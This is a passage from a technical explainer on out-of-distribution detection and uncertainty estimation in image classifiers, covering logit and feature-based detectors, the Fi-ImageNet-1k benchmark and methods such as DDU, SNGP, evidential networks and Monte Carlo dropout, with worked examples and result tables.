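| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Neither method reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The improvement carried over to images of house numbers, which were not in either network's training data. It did not carry over to classrooms or CIFAR-100, so training on noise helped little with unfamiliar photographs of ordinary objects.

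The theorem still applies to the retrained networks because they are also ReLU networks. The median factor by which noise had to be enlarged to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After Hein and colleagues forced the values back into the valid range, the share of CIFAR-10 images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, but the share for house numbers was still 50.2%.

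### An extra class that dominates far away

A guarantee for distant inputs requires a change to the network itself. Bayesian output layers can reduce the overconfidence, though they don't always bring it down to the ideal level. Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class isn't enough, because its logit grows in proportion to distance like all the others and may lose to them. In their method, PreLoad, the extra logit uses the squares of the features:

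z_extra(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ positive,

where gⱼ(x) is the j-th feature. Suppose the features grow in proportion to r, the largest ordinary logit is 2r and the extra logit is 0.1r² − 5. At r = 10, the ordinary class wins by 20 to 5. At r = 30, the extra class wins by 85 to 60, and its lead keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues prove that the original classes can then never reach a confidence that tends to 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class wins far out along almost every ray, under a mild condition like the one above.

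The tests used noise multiplied by 10,000 and six test sets that were more realistic, four of other images and two of noise. The table gives the FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that each detector accepts, averaged over five training runs. The results on the multiplied noise were the same for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

| Detector | Enlarged noise | Realistic sets, CIFAR-10 | Realistic sets, CIFAR-100 |
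|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after standard training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Density model of the features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The ordinary extra class was unreliable on enlarged noise, while PreLoad never failed there. The ordinary class's 20% average, with a reported error of 20 points, is what one complete failure in five runs would produce. The two methods did about equally well on the realistic sets, so squaring the features seems to add little for such inputs. Both trained their extra class on 300,000 unrelated photographs, which probably explains most of their advantage over standard training.

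Kang and colleagues describe a mechanism that may explain why squaring the features would not help more. If an unfamiliar photograph produces weak features, their squares are small too, so the extra logit stays close to its bias b. If a photograph of a fur seal produces the same features as one of a sea lion, it also gets the same extra logit.

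## How well can a trained network flag unfamiliar inputs?

A detector can distinguish a fur seal from a sea lion only if the network's features for the two differ, and it has to find the difference without any examples of fur seals. Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to a finished network without retraining it. They use the network's logits, its features or both.

The usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones at that threshold, so an FPR@95 of 95% is no better than chance.

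### Scores from the logits

The confidence, which the detection literature calls the maximum softmax probability, does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Suppose the network for cats, dogs and rabbits gives a cat photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0, as before, and an aeroplane photograph the logits 1, −2 and −3. Every logit is 3 lower for the aeroplane, so every exponential is smaller by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The network is therefore 94% confident that each photograph shows a cat.

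Two other scores keep the level. The maximum logit is simply the largest zₖ. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits,

ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Papers often define energy with a minus sign, so familiar inputs have low energy. Here a higher score always means a more familiar input.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
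| 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.70 |

The energy score separates the cat from the aeroplane, and so does the maximum logit. The three scores are closely related, because the definition of the softmax gives

energy score = maximum logit − ln(confidence).

For a confident prediction the last term is close to zero, so energy and maximum logit are nearly equal. They differ more when several classes have logits close to the maximum, as in the last row, which might describe a photograph of a cat beside a dog. That photograph ranks far below the single cat by confidence but slightly above it by energy.

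Training does not directly control the overall level of an image's logits, because adding the same number to all of them changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. If familiar inputs get higher logits, this is a by-product of training and may be stronger in some networks than in others.

### Scores from the features

The best-known feature score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let h(x) be the features of an input, μ_c the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary around their class averages. The squared distance to class c is

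D_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

and the familiarity score is minus the smallest D_c. If the features are uncorrelated, D_c is a sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. The method amounts to fitting one bell curve per class, so it is a density model of the features and shares the limits of such models.

A relative version also computes the distance D₀ to the average of the whole training set, using the covariance of the whole set, and subtracts it:

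score = −min over c of [D_c(x) − D₀(x)].

Suppose the cat-and-dog network has two features. The first has an average of −3 for cats and 3 for dogs, with a variance of 1 within each class. The second tracks brightness and has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in each class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the first feature has a variance of 10 over the whole training set.

A very dark photograph of a typical dog might have the features (3, 4), which puts it at a squared distance of 16 from the dog average. A strange object halfway between the classes, at (0, 0), has a squared distance of 9 from both class averages, so the dark dog ranks as less familiar than the strange object under the plain score. Subtracting the squared distances to the overall average, 16.9 and 0, gives relative distances of −0.9 for the dog and 9 for the object, so the object now ranks as less familiar. Brightness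 cancels because it varies as much within each class as it does overall.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the bell-curve assumption. The detector rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example. It has to search the training set for every input. Rescaling to length 1 can also improve the Mahalanobis distance. The "normalised" versions below include this step.

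### Scores that use both

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits. An engineer first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, the detector measures the length r(x) of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions. It multiplies r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that on training data the result is as large on average as the maximum logit. The product v = α r(x) then acts as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class, whose probability is

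exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)).

With the logits 4, 1 and 0, this probability is 0.11 if v is 2 and 0.87 if v is 6. It depends only on v minus the energy score, so ViM in effect compares the unexplained part of the features with the energy score.

The activation-shaping detector ASH sets most of an image's features to zero, enlarges the rest, recomputes the logits and takes their energy score. It needs no access to the training data.

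### Strays from ImageNet itself

To test a detector, researchers need photographs that belong to none of the network's classes. If they collect these separately, the photographs may also differ in camera, resolution or style, and a detector can rely on those differences without recognising new classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by taking its unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet's own validation set.

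An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these. They were given a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the classes that a vision model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. They accepted an image only if they could name what it showed and it contained no object from the thousand classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

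Of the 2,597 images, 962 contained an ImageNet class and 980 remained ambiguous or disputed. The other 655 form the test set and show 522 kinds of thing. They include a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) that ImageNet labels "electric ray", a tayra labelled "weasel" and a cloudy sky labelled "wool". In slightly more than half of the test images, the object is a close relative of the class in the original label.

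Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks. The table gives the FPR@95 for nine of the detectors on four of the networks. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, while the Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and EVA02-L were also trained on the larger version of ImageNet. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, learned its features from unlabelled images, and the team added an output layer for ImageNet.

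| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Normalised relative Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
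| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 94.2% |

The lowest figure, 64.4%, was also the lowest for any combination of the eight networks and 21 detectors, so even the best combination accepts almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. Another 22 networks did no better. With 655 images, the sampling error is below 3.9 points at 95% confidence, too small to change this conclusion.

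The benefit of each refinement depends on the network. The energy score, which keeps the level of the logits, accepted nine percentage points fewer unfamiliar inputs than confidence did on DINOv3, but it did worse than confidence on ResNet-50. Plain Mahalanobis distance works well on the Vision Transformer but is nearly useless on DINOv3, where its FPR@95 was 93.0%. Normalising the features and using the relative distance cut this to 64.4% on DINOv3 and made almost no difference on the Vision Transformer.

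Older test sets are much easier than this one. With the best detector for each set, EVA02-L accepted 1.2% of a collection of plants, 5.8% of the broad OpenImage-O collection and 16.9% of the NINCO photographs, compared with 65.0% here. All of these figures are optimistic because the best of 21 detectors was chosen after seeing the results, which nobody can do for future inputs.

The new set is also deliberately made up of hard cases. Human checkers had once mistaken every image in it for an example of an ImageNet class. The 64.4% figure indicates how detectors perform on the closest near-OOD images, and a system in ordinary use would probably miss a smaller share.

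### The right names for the wrong things

The lowest FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for any kind of model was about 51%, from a vision-language model. Such a model turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare, so it can classify a photograph by finding the closest class name. To detect unfamiliar images, an engineer adds names of things outside the classes and computes

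s(x) = Σ_c a(x, c) / (Σ_c a(x, c) + Σ_m a(x, m)).

Here c runs over the class names, m runs over the added names, and a(x, t) is exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos(x, t) is the similarity between image and name. Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to the class name "weasel" and 0.32 to the added name "tayra", and the terms for all other names are negligible. The "tayra" term is then e², or about 7.4, times the "weasel" term, so the class names make up only 12% of the total. The score is therefore 0.12, and the detector flags the image. If "tayra" is missing from the added names, the score is 1 and the detector accepts the image as a weasel.

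The results therefore depend heavily on the added names. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the best scores without added names accepted 77.8% of the images. Adding 5,000 dictionary words lowered this to 74.6%. Adding 20 easily confused neighbours of each class, suggested by GPT-5.4, lowered it to 58.6%, and to about 51% for the best single model. GPT-5.4 had also described the images for the annotators, so the names it suggested may suit this test set unusually well.

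With the 522 correct names supplied, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model accepted only 6.0%. This is not a practical way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it requires knowing in advance what they will be. But it means that the models' image features do distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes, and that the missing information was which distinctions to look for.

### The best detector changes with the network

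ASH was among the weakest detectors in the table, but it can be one of the stronger ones. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested it alongside ten established detectors and a new one of their own, using three ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
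|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.887 | 0.522 | 0.454 |
| SCALE (enlarges features without removing any) | 0.905 | 0.686 | 0.711 |
| AdaSCALE (sets the enlargement for each image) | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.826 |
| Normalised relative Mahalanobis | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| Vendi novelty score | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.888 |

On ResNet-50, ASH clearly beats plain confidence. On Swin-T, a small transformer, ASH's AUROC is below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Reversing the score would help on Swin-T, but an engineer couldn't know that without unfamiliar examples to test on.

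Pasarkar and Dieng note that such methods assume features are larger on average for familiar images. This need not hold for transformers. However, architecture can't be the whole explanation, because ASH also did badly on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.898 for confidence. Tuning may also have contributed. The team chose the settings of ASH and most other detectors using images of random noise, so that no real unfamiliar data would influence the choice, and settings that work on noise may not work well on photographs.

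Their own detector asks how much an image would add to the variety of a class. Let a be the squared cosine between the image's features and the main direction of the class, and let λ be the average of a over the class's training examples. The added variety is then roughly proportional to

2 − 2a/λ,

which is zero for a typical member and 2 for an image whose features are at right angles to the class. The detector weights this by the network's probabilities and adds it up over the likeliest classes. It came first on Swin-T and stayed close to the leader elsewhere, though it still needs testing by people who did not invent it. It also took less than a millisecond per image on ResNet-50, including the network's own run, compared with 65 milliseconds for normalised relative Mahalanobis.

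The ranking of detection scores can even depend on the metric. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, energy has a better FPR@95 than confidence (67.2% against 70.5%) but a worse AUROC (0.689 against 0.744).

### Networks without classes

Researchers have developed these detectors almost entirely on image classifiers. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tried 15 of them on graph neural networks that predict a numerical property of a material, such as its refractive index, from its atomic structure. They held out one group of materials at a time, such as nitrides or hexagonal crystals, trained the networks on the rest, and tested how well each detector distinguished the held-out materials from the others. Five properties, four network designs and 15 groupings gave 264 usable combinations.

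The detectors did little better than guessing. The best, which used cosine similarity to the closest training example, had an average AUROC of 0.531, and the worst had 0.496.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, using labels that marked which materials had been held back. For refractive index and shear modulus, its AUROC averaged 0.60 and was close to 1 in some combinations, so the features contained information that the detectors had failed to use. For the other three properties, the average was 0.50 or slightly less, and a small neural network did no better, so the features held almost no information that a detector could use. The team suggests that a network can predict a crystal's bulk modulus from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, so it doesn't need to retain the details of the crystal's composition.

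However, in 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's predictions were no worse on the held-back materials than on familiar ones, so missing the shift would do little damage. In the other 153, the cosine detector did better where the predictions were worse. Its AUROC rose by about 0.18 each time the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error doubled, although this ratio explained less than half of the variation in AUROC.

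### Faults in the tests

A very low score can also come from a mistake in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector therefore rated memos as very familiar, which counted as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos from this data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 on them. The Mahalanobis detector's score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

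A classifier trained with the right labels could separate memos from the other documents perfectly, even in the faulty test. Balachandran used this to build a check that doesn't require retraining the network. The check flags a suspected leak when such a classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors stays below 0.65. In a trial, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

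Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairings of image datasets. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, and that pairing is hard but contains no leak. This fault therefore seems rare in standard image tests, though the audit did not include ImageNet-scale tests.

A more common problem is that some supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects. A detector that correctly accepts a photograph of an ImageNet class is then marked wrong. The NINCO team removed such photographs from samples of 11 older test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that using the cleaned samples lowered EVA02-L's average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, and from 40.2% to 15.1% on one set of plants and animals. Older results on these sets therefore understate how well detectors can perform.

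### What the features leave out

Some failures remain on clean tests, and Li and colleagues trace them to how classifiers learn. They trained a small ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of new photographs correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. Logit scores can't recover the missing information, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

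To measure this problem in ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have these labels, so the oracle's AUROC on new images estimates the best that any score based on those features could achieve. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand.

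Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. In the materials tests, though, the linear classifier and the small neural network differed by only 0.02 on average.

### Distances that count everything

Even when some features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, variation in the other features can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 768 independent, normally distributed features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in just one of them, by five standard deviations. That feature alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 768. Among familiar images, this sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39, while the shift adds only 25 on average, so the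 AUROC is about 0.67. With 32 features, the standard deviation would be 8 and the AUROC about 0.95.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the Mahalanobis detector an unfair advantage. They analysed the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together and kept the number of main directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best detection. AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average, and the gap to the oracle nearly closed for the Vision Transformers.

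The useful directions differ between kinds of unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that helped a Vision Transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and a set of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to suppress irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but they improved the Vision Transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all. Li and colleagues also tried adding the confidence and Mahalanobis scores, which helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

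### Doubt about the label

Another weakness of logit scores is that they measure the network's uncertainty about the label, not whether the input is familiar. An ordinary photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, which are all ImageNet classes. The network can reasonably split its probability among the three labels even though it was trained on many such photographs.

Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet photographs with several correct labels. Networks' predictions were much less confident on these than on other familiar photographs. When the team used only these photographs as the familiar inputs and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar ones, logit scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. The energy score should in principle handle competing labels, as in the example of the cat beside the dog, but it didn't solve the problem.

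The opposite error, accepting an unfamiliar image as familiar, occurs when the image strongly suggests one label. ImageNet networks were as confident on photographs of striped patterns as on familiar photographs, and every logit score was close to chance at telling the two apart. A small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar test sets, a detector based on confidence accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average.

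Li and colleagues report a similar failure with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. When the sentences came from image captions, at least 95% of them were classified as familiar using the logit scores. This failure is less serious than it looks, because the caption data use the same three labels as the training data. The model may therefore handle this shift correctly, in which case its confidence is justified.

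### How far does scale help?

Larger networks with broader pretraining detect unfamiliar images better. A network trained on three classes that don't include dogs is unlikely to learn what a dog looks like, while training on thousands of classes, or on millions of varied images, requires it to distinguish far more. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of networks in which one network of each pair had first trained on the larger ImageNet. The broader training lowered the FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k in every pair, by 4.7 points on average.

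Li and colleagues measured the effect across twelve networks, from a small ResNet to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of the maximum logit fell from 84.6% for ResNet-18 to 44.8% for DINOv2. But the oracle's shortfall shrank very slowly and was still above 0.05 for DINOv2. The best of six practical detectors performed worse than the oracle on every network, and using unfamiliar data to choose the right directions closed much of the gap. This means that the largest networks contain much of the useful information, but the detectors fail to pick it out.

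Some of the gain from pretraining comes from earlier exposure to the supposedly new classes. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from the larger ImageNet, so a network pretrained on that collection has already learned those classes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for such networks while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Consistent with this, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L, which had trained on the larger ImageNet with its labels, accepted 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, while the much larger DINOv3-7B, which had not, accepted 38.4%. The two networks differ in other ways too, so prior exposure may account for only part of the difference.

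Li and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes answers the wrong question and has no easy fix. Their experiments show that this method can't be dependable for every kind of input, but it often works well on plainly different images. On the plant collection, seven of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted less than 2% of the images as familiar when paired with their best detector.

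### When the kind of shift is known

Detection is also easier if an engineer knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect, because the engineer can then select the relevant features or give a vision-language model suitable names. The next table compares the added names on three test sets, again using FPR@95 averaged over the eight vision-language models of Rozumnyi and colleagues.

| Added names | Plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
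|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| Easily confused neighbours of each class | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The list of dictionary words detects almost all of the plants but few of the near relatives of ImageNet's classes. The list of neighbours does better on the relatives but far worse on the plants. Combining the two lists is sensible when you don't know what inputs to expect, but the combination is the best of the three options only on NINCO.

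A network can also be trained with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues consider this the most natural remedy, again provided that the examples in that class resemble the inputs that later arrive. They doubt that this is realistic for a self-driving car, which will keep encountering new kinds of object.

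## Can one network be trained to report what it does not know?

The detectors described so far use the features of an already trained network. Engineers can also change the training, either so that the features preserve more of the differences between inputs or so that the network outputs a measure of epistemic uncertainty alongside the class probabilities.

A small example shows why ordinary calibration does not achieve this. Suppose an observer has seen one animal on the remote island, and it was a cat. What is the chance that the next one is a cat too? Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, discuss the estimate

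(s + a) / (N + 2a),

where s is the number of cats among N animals and a sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 50%. With a = 0 the answer is 100%, and with a = 1 it is 67%. Only a = 0 is right on average whatever the true share of cats, but it produces absurd certainty after one animal. After 900 cats in 1,000 animals the two settings give 90.0% and 89.9%. Held-out data come from the region where examples are plentiful, so they say almost nothing about which a to choose, although the choice matters greatly where examples are scarce.

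### Keeping different inputs apart

A network that learned to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. This is feature collapse: the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, and no distance or density computed from those features can separate them again. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe the usual remedy, which is to make distances between features follow distances between inputs:

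A‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ B‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Here h(x) is the feature vector of x, and A and B are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features.

One way to impose the bounds is a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that keeps the size of the network's derivatives close to a chosen value. It is slow, because training must then differentiate the derivatives. A cheaper way is spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. That gives only the upper bound. The lower one comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most L, the triangle inequality gives

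(1 − L)‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ + g(x₁) − x₂ − g(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With L = 0.5, a block can at most halve a distance, but ten such blocks can shrink it a thousandfold. With L above 1, the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Engineers often allow more stretching than that. For example, *probly*, a software library and benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), sets the limit per layer at 6 for one of these methods. Reducing the number of dimensions is a harder obstacle, because no continuous map into fewer dimensions can keep all inputs apart, and a ResNet-50 turns a photograph of about 150,000 numbers into 2,048 features. Training therefore encourages the network to preserve distances, but the network may still confuse a particular pair of inputs.

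### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax with a radial basis function layer. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a running average of its features during training, and the network's output for that class is

exp(−‖h(x) − e_c‖² / 2σ²).

DUQ's largest output picks the class and also serves as the familiarity score. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this score doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the cat centroid is at −3 and the dog centroid at 3, with σ = 1, a blurred photograph halfway between them at 0 and a strange object at 6 both score 0.011, because each is 3 from the nearest centroid.

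SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, puts a Gaussian process on top of the features. Its variance is low near training examples and rises away from them. For a single noise-free example and a standard kernel, the variance at feature distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An exact Gaussian process would compare each input with the whole training set, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed number of random functions of the features. It then shrinks the logits according to their variance. With two classes, a common approximation gives

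confidence = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), m is the average gap between the logits and v is the variance of that gap. A gap of 3 means 95% confidence if v is 0 and 79% if v is 10.

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers are needed. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections. Afterwards it runs the training set through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. This is close to the Mahalanobis detector, except that the network has the distance constraint and each class gets its own covariance matrix. For each input, DDU reports the density of the features, which measures familiarity, and the entropy of the softmax, which measures ambiguity and is highest when all classes are equally probable. If the density is low, the user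 should disregard the entropy.

The test of this separation mixed ordinary handwritten digits with deliberately ambiguous ones and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The entropy distinguished clear digits from ambiguous ones, but on clothing it could take almost any value. The density distinguished clothing from digits in a constrained ResNet-18, but the two overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, older networks without the constraint. As the training set grew from 1% to 10% of the data, the density of new digits rose while the entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result if density tracks epistemic uncertainty, which falls with more data, and entropy tracks aleatoric uncertainty, which does not.

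Other tests also favour the constraint. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) added spectral normalisation to four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from one network's features. The correlation between the estimates and the expected excess error rose by 0.10 to 0.11 for each method. Preserved distances may not have caused the gain, though, because spectral normalisation also restrains the weights in general. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP had higher entropy on unfamiliar images than a plain ResNet-18 or one with dropout, both of which had low entropy.

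### When the shift is gradual

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how such methods respond as familiar images gradually change. They sorted predictions from most to least certain and measured how well this order put right answers before wrong ones. A random order scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. They call this calibration, but it measures ranking, so a network whose confidence is always 30 points too high could still score 100%.

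One experiment added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Another used a driving simulator, where networks trained on midday scenes had to label every pixel as the sun went down. The table includes MIR, which counters feature collapse differently, by training the network to reconstruct the input from its features.

| Method | CIFAR-10 with noise | Driving scenes, midday to dusk |
|---|---|---|
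| Plain softmax | 43.4% | 25.9% |
| DUQ | 37.2% | – |
| DDU | 34.3% | – |
| SNGP | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| MIR | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 65.5% | 91.2% |

SNGP did about as well as dropout on noise but much worse than dropout on the more realistic shift, though both SNGP and MIR did far better than the plain network. At dusk, all the networks tended to label the sky as a building, and the plain network was the most confident in that wrong label.

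Strengthening the distance constraint did not reliably improve detection. Postels and colleagues suspect this is because these methods measure the distance between images pixel by pixel. By that measure, a photograph of a cat shifted slightly to one side can be further from the original than a copy with a small unfamiliar object added. A network that preserves pixel distances may therefore not preserve the differences that matter for detection. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that pretraining on more and better data improved the uncertainty estimates, while the choice of prior had a relatively small effect.

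### Networks that output evidence

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. For K classes it produces positive numbers α₁ to α_K, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which behave like counts of examples seen. In the version that Hofman and colleagues tested, αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1, where zₖ is the logit. With S for the sum of the αₖ,

probability of class k = αₖ / S, and vacuity = K / S.

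The vacuity measures epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and rabbits, the parameters 1, 1, 1 and 100, 100, 100 both give each class a probability of one third, so a softmax output would be identical in both cases. The vacuity is 1 in the first case, which indicates ignorance, and 0.01 in the second, which indicates strong evidence that the input is ambiguous.

The trouble is that no training label tells the network how large S should be. Consider a kind of photograph that shows a dog 60% of the time, and suppose the network already has the average right. The evidential loss here is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, which works out as

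0.48 + 0.48 / (S + 1).

The loss is 0.56 for S = 5 and 0.481 for S = 500. More evidence always lowers it, whether the training set contains ten such photographs or ten thousand. To stop S from growing without limit, the method adds a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards the uniform one. Loss and penalty both apply once per example, so the point where they balance depends on the penalty's weight and not on the number of examples. Hofman and colleagues used a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

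Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, conclude from earlier analyses of this problem that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. They may rank inputs by uncertainty, but their values reflect the penalty. Since S equals K plus the sum of exp(zₖ), vacuity falls exactly when the energy score rises, so vacuity and the energy score rank a network's inputs identically. Only the training is new, and ordinary training examples do not directly constrain S for an aeroplane.

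Posterior networks try to fix this by basing the evidence for each class on its training data. They estimate the density p(h | k) of each class k in feature space and set αₖ = 1 + Nₖ p(h | k), where Nₖ is the number of training examples of the class. The evidence for a class therefore grows with its number of examples and vanishes where its density does. But the method depends entirely on the learned features and densities. If the network maps a dog to the features of a cat, it still assigns the dog the evidence for cats.

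### Averaging over possible weights

Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between runs of the same network. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the individual runs counts as aleatoric, and the remainder counts as epistemic. If every run assigns a photograph a 50% probability of cat and 50% of dog, the total is 0.69 and the epistemic part is zero. If half of the runs assign 95% to cat and the other half 95% to dog, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but each run has an entropy of only 0.20, so the epistemic part is 0.49.

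Hofman and colleagues ran the network 100 times per input with half of the units switched off, so each prediction can take a hundred times the computation of a single run. The disagreement between runs also depends on the dropout rate. For a single unit with weight w and input x, and the usual rescaling, the variance between runs at a dropout rate of one half is (wx)². This variance doesn't go to zero as more data make the estimate of w more precise, although epistemic uncertainty should.

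A Bayesian last layer needs less computation. It keeps the features fixed and learns a bell curve over only the output layer's weights. One pass gives the mean and variance of each logit, and sampling a hundred sets of logits then takes little extra computation. With this method, the uncertainty does shrink with data. Suppose a weight starts with a variance of 1 and each training example adds 0.1 units of information about it. After n examples, its variance is 1/(1 + 0.1n). If an input's feature has the value 3 and the logit gap is also 3, the earlier formula gives 86% confidence after ten examples and 95% after ten thousand, which is the same confidence an ordinary output layer gives.

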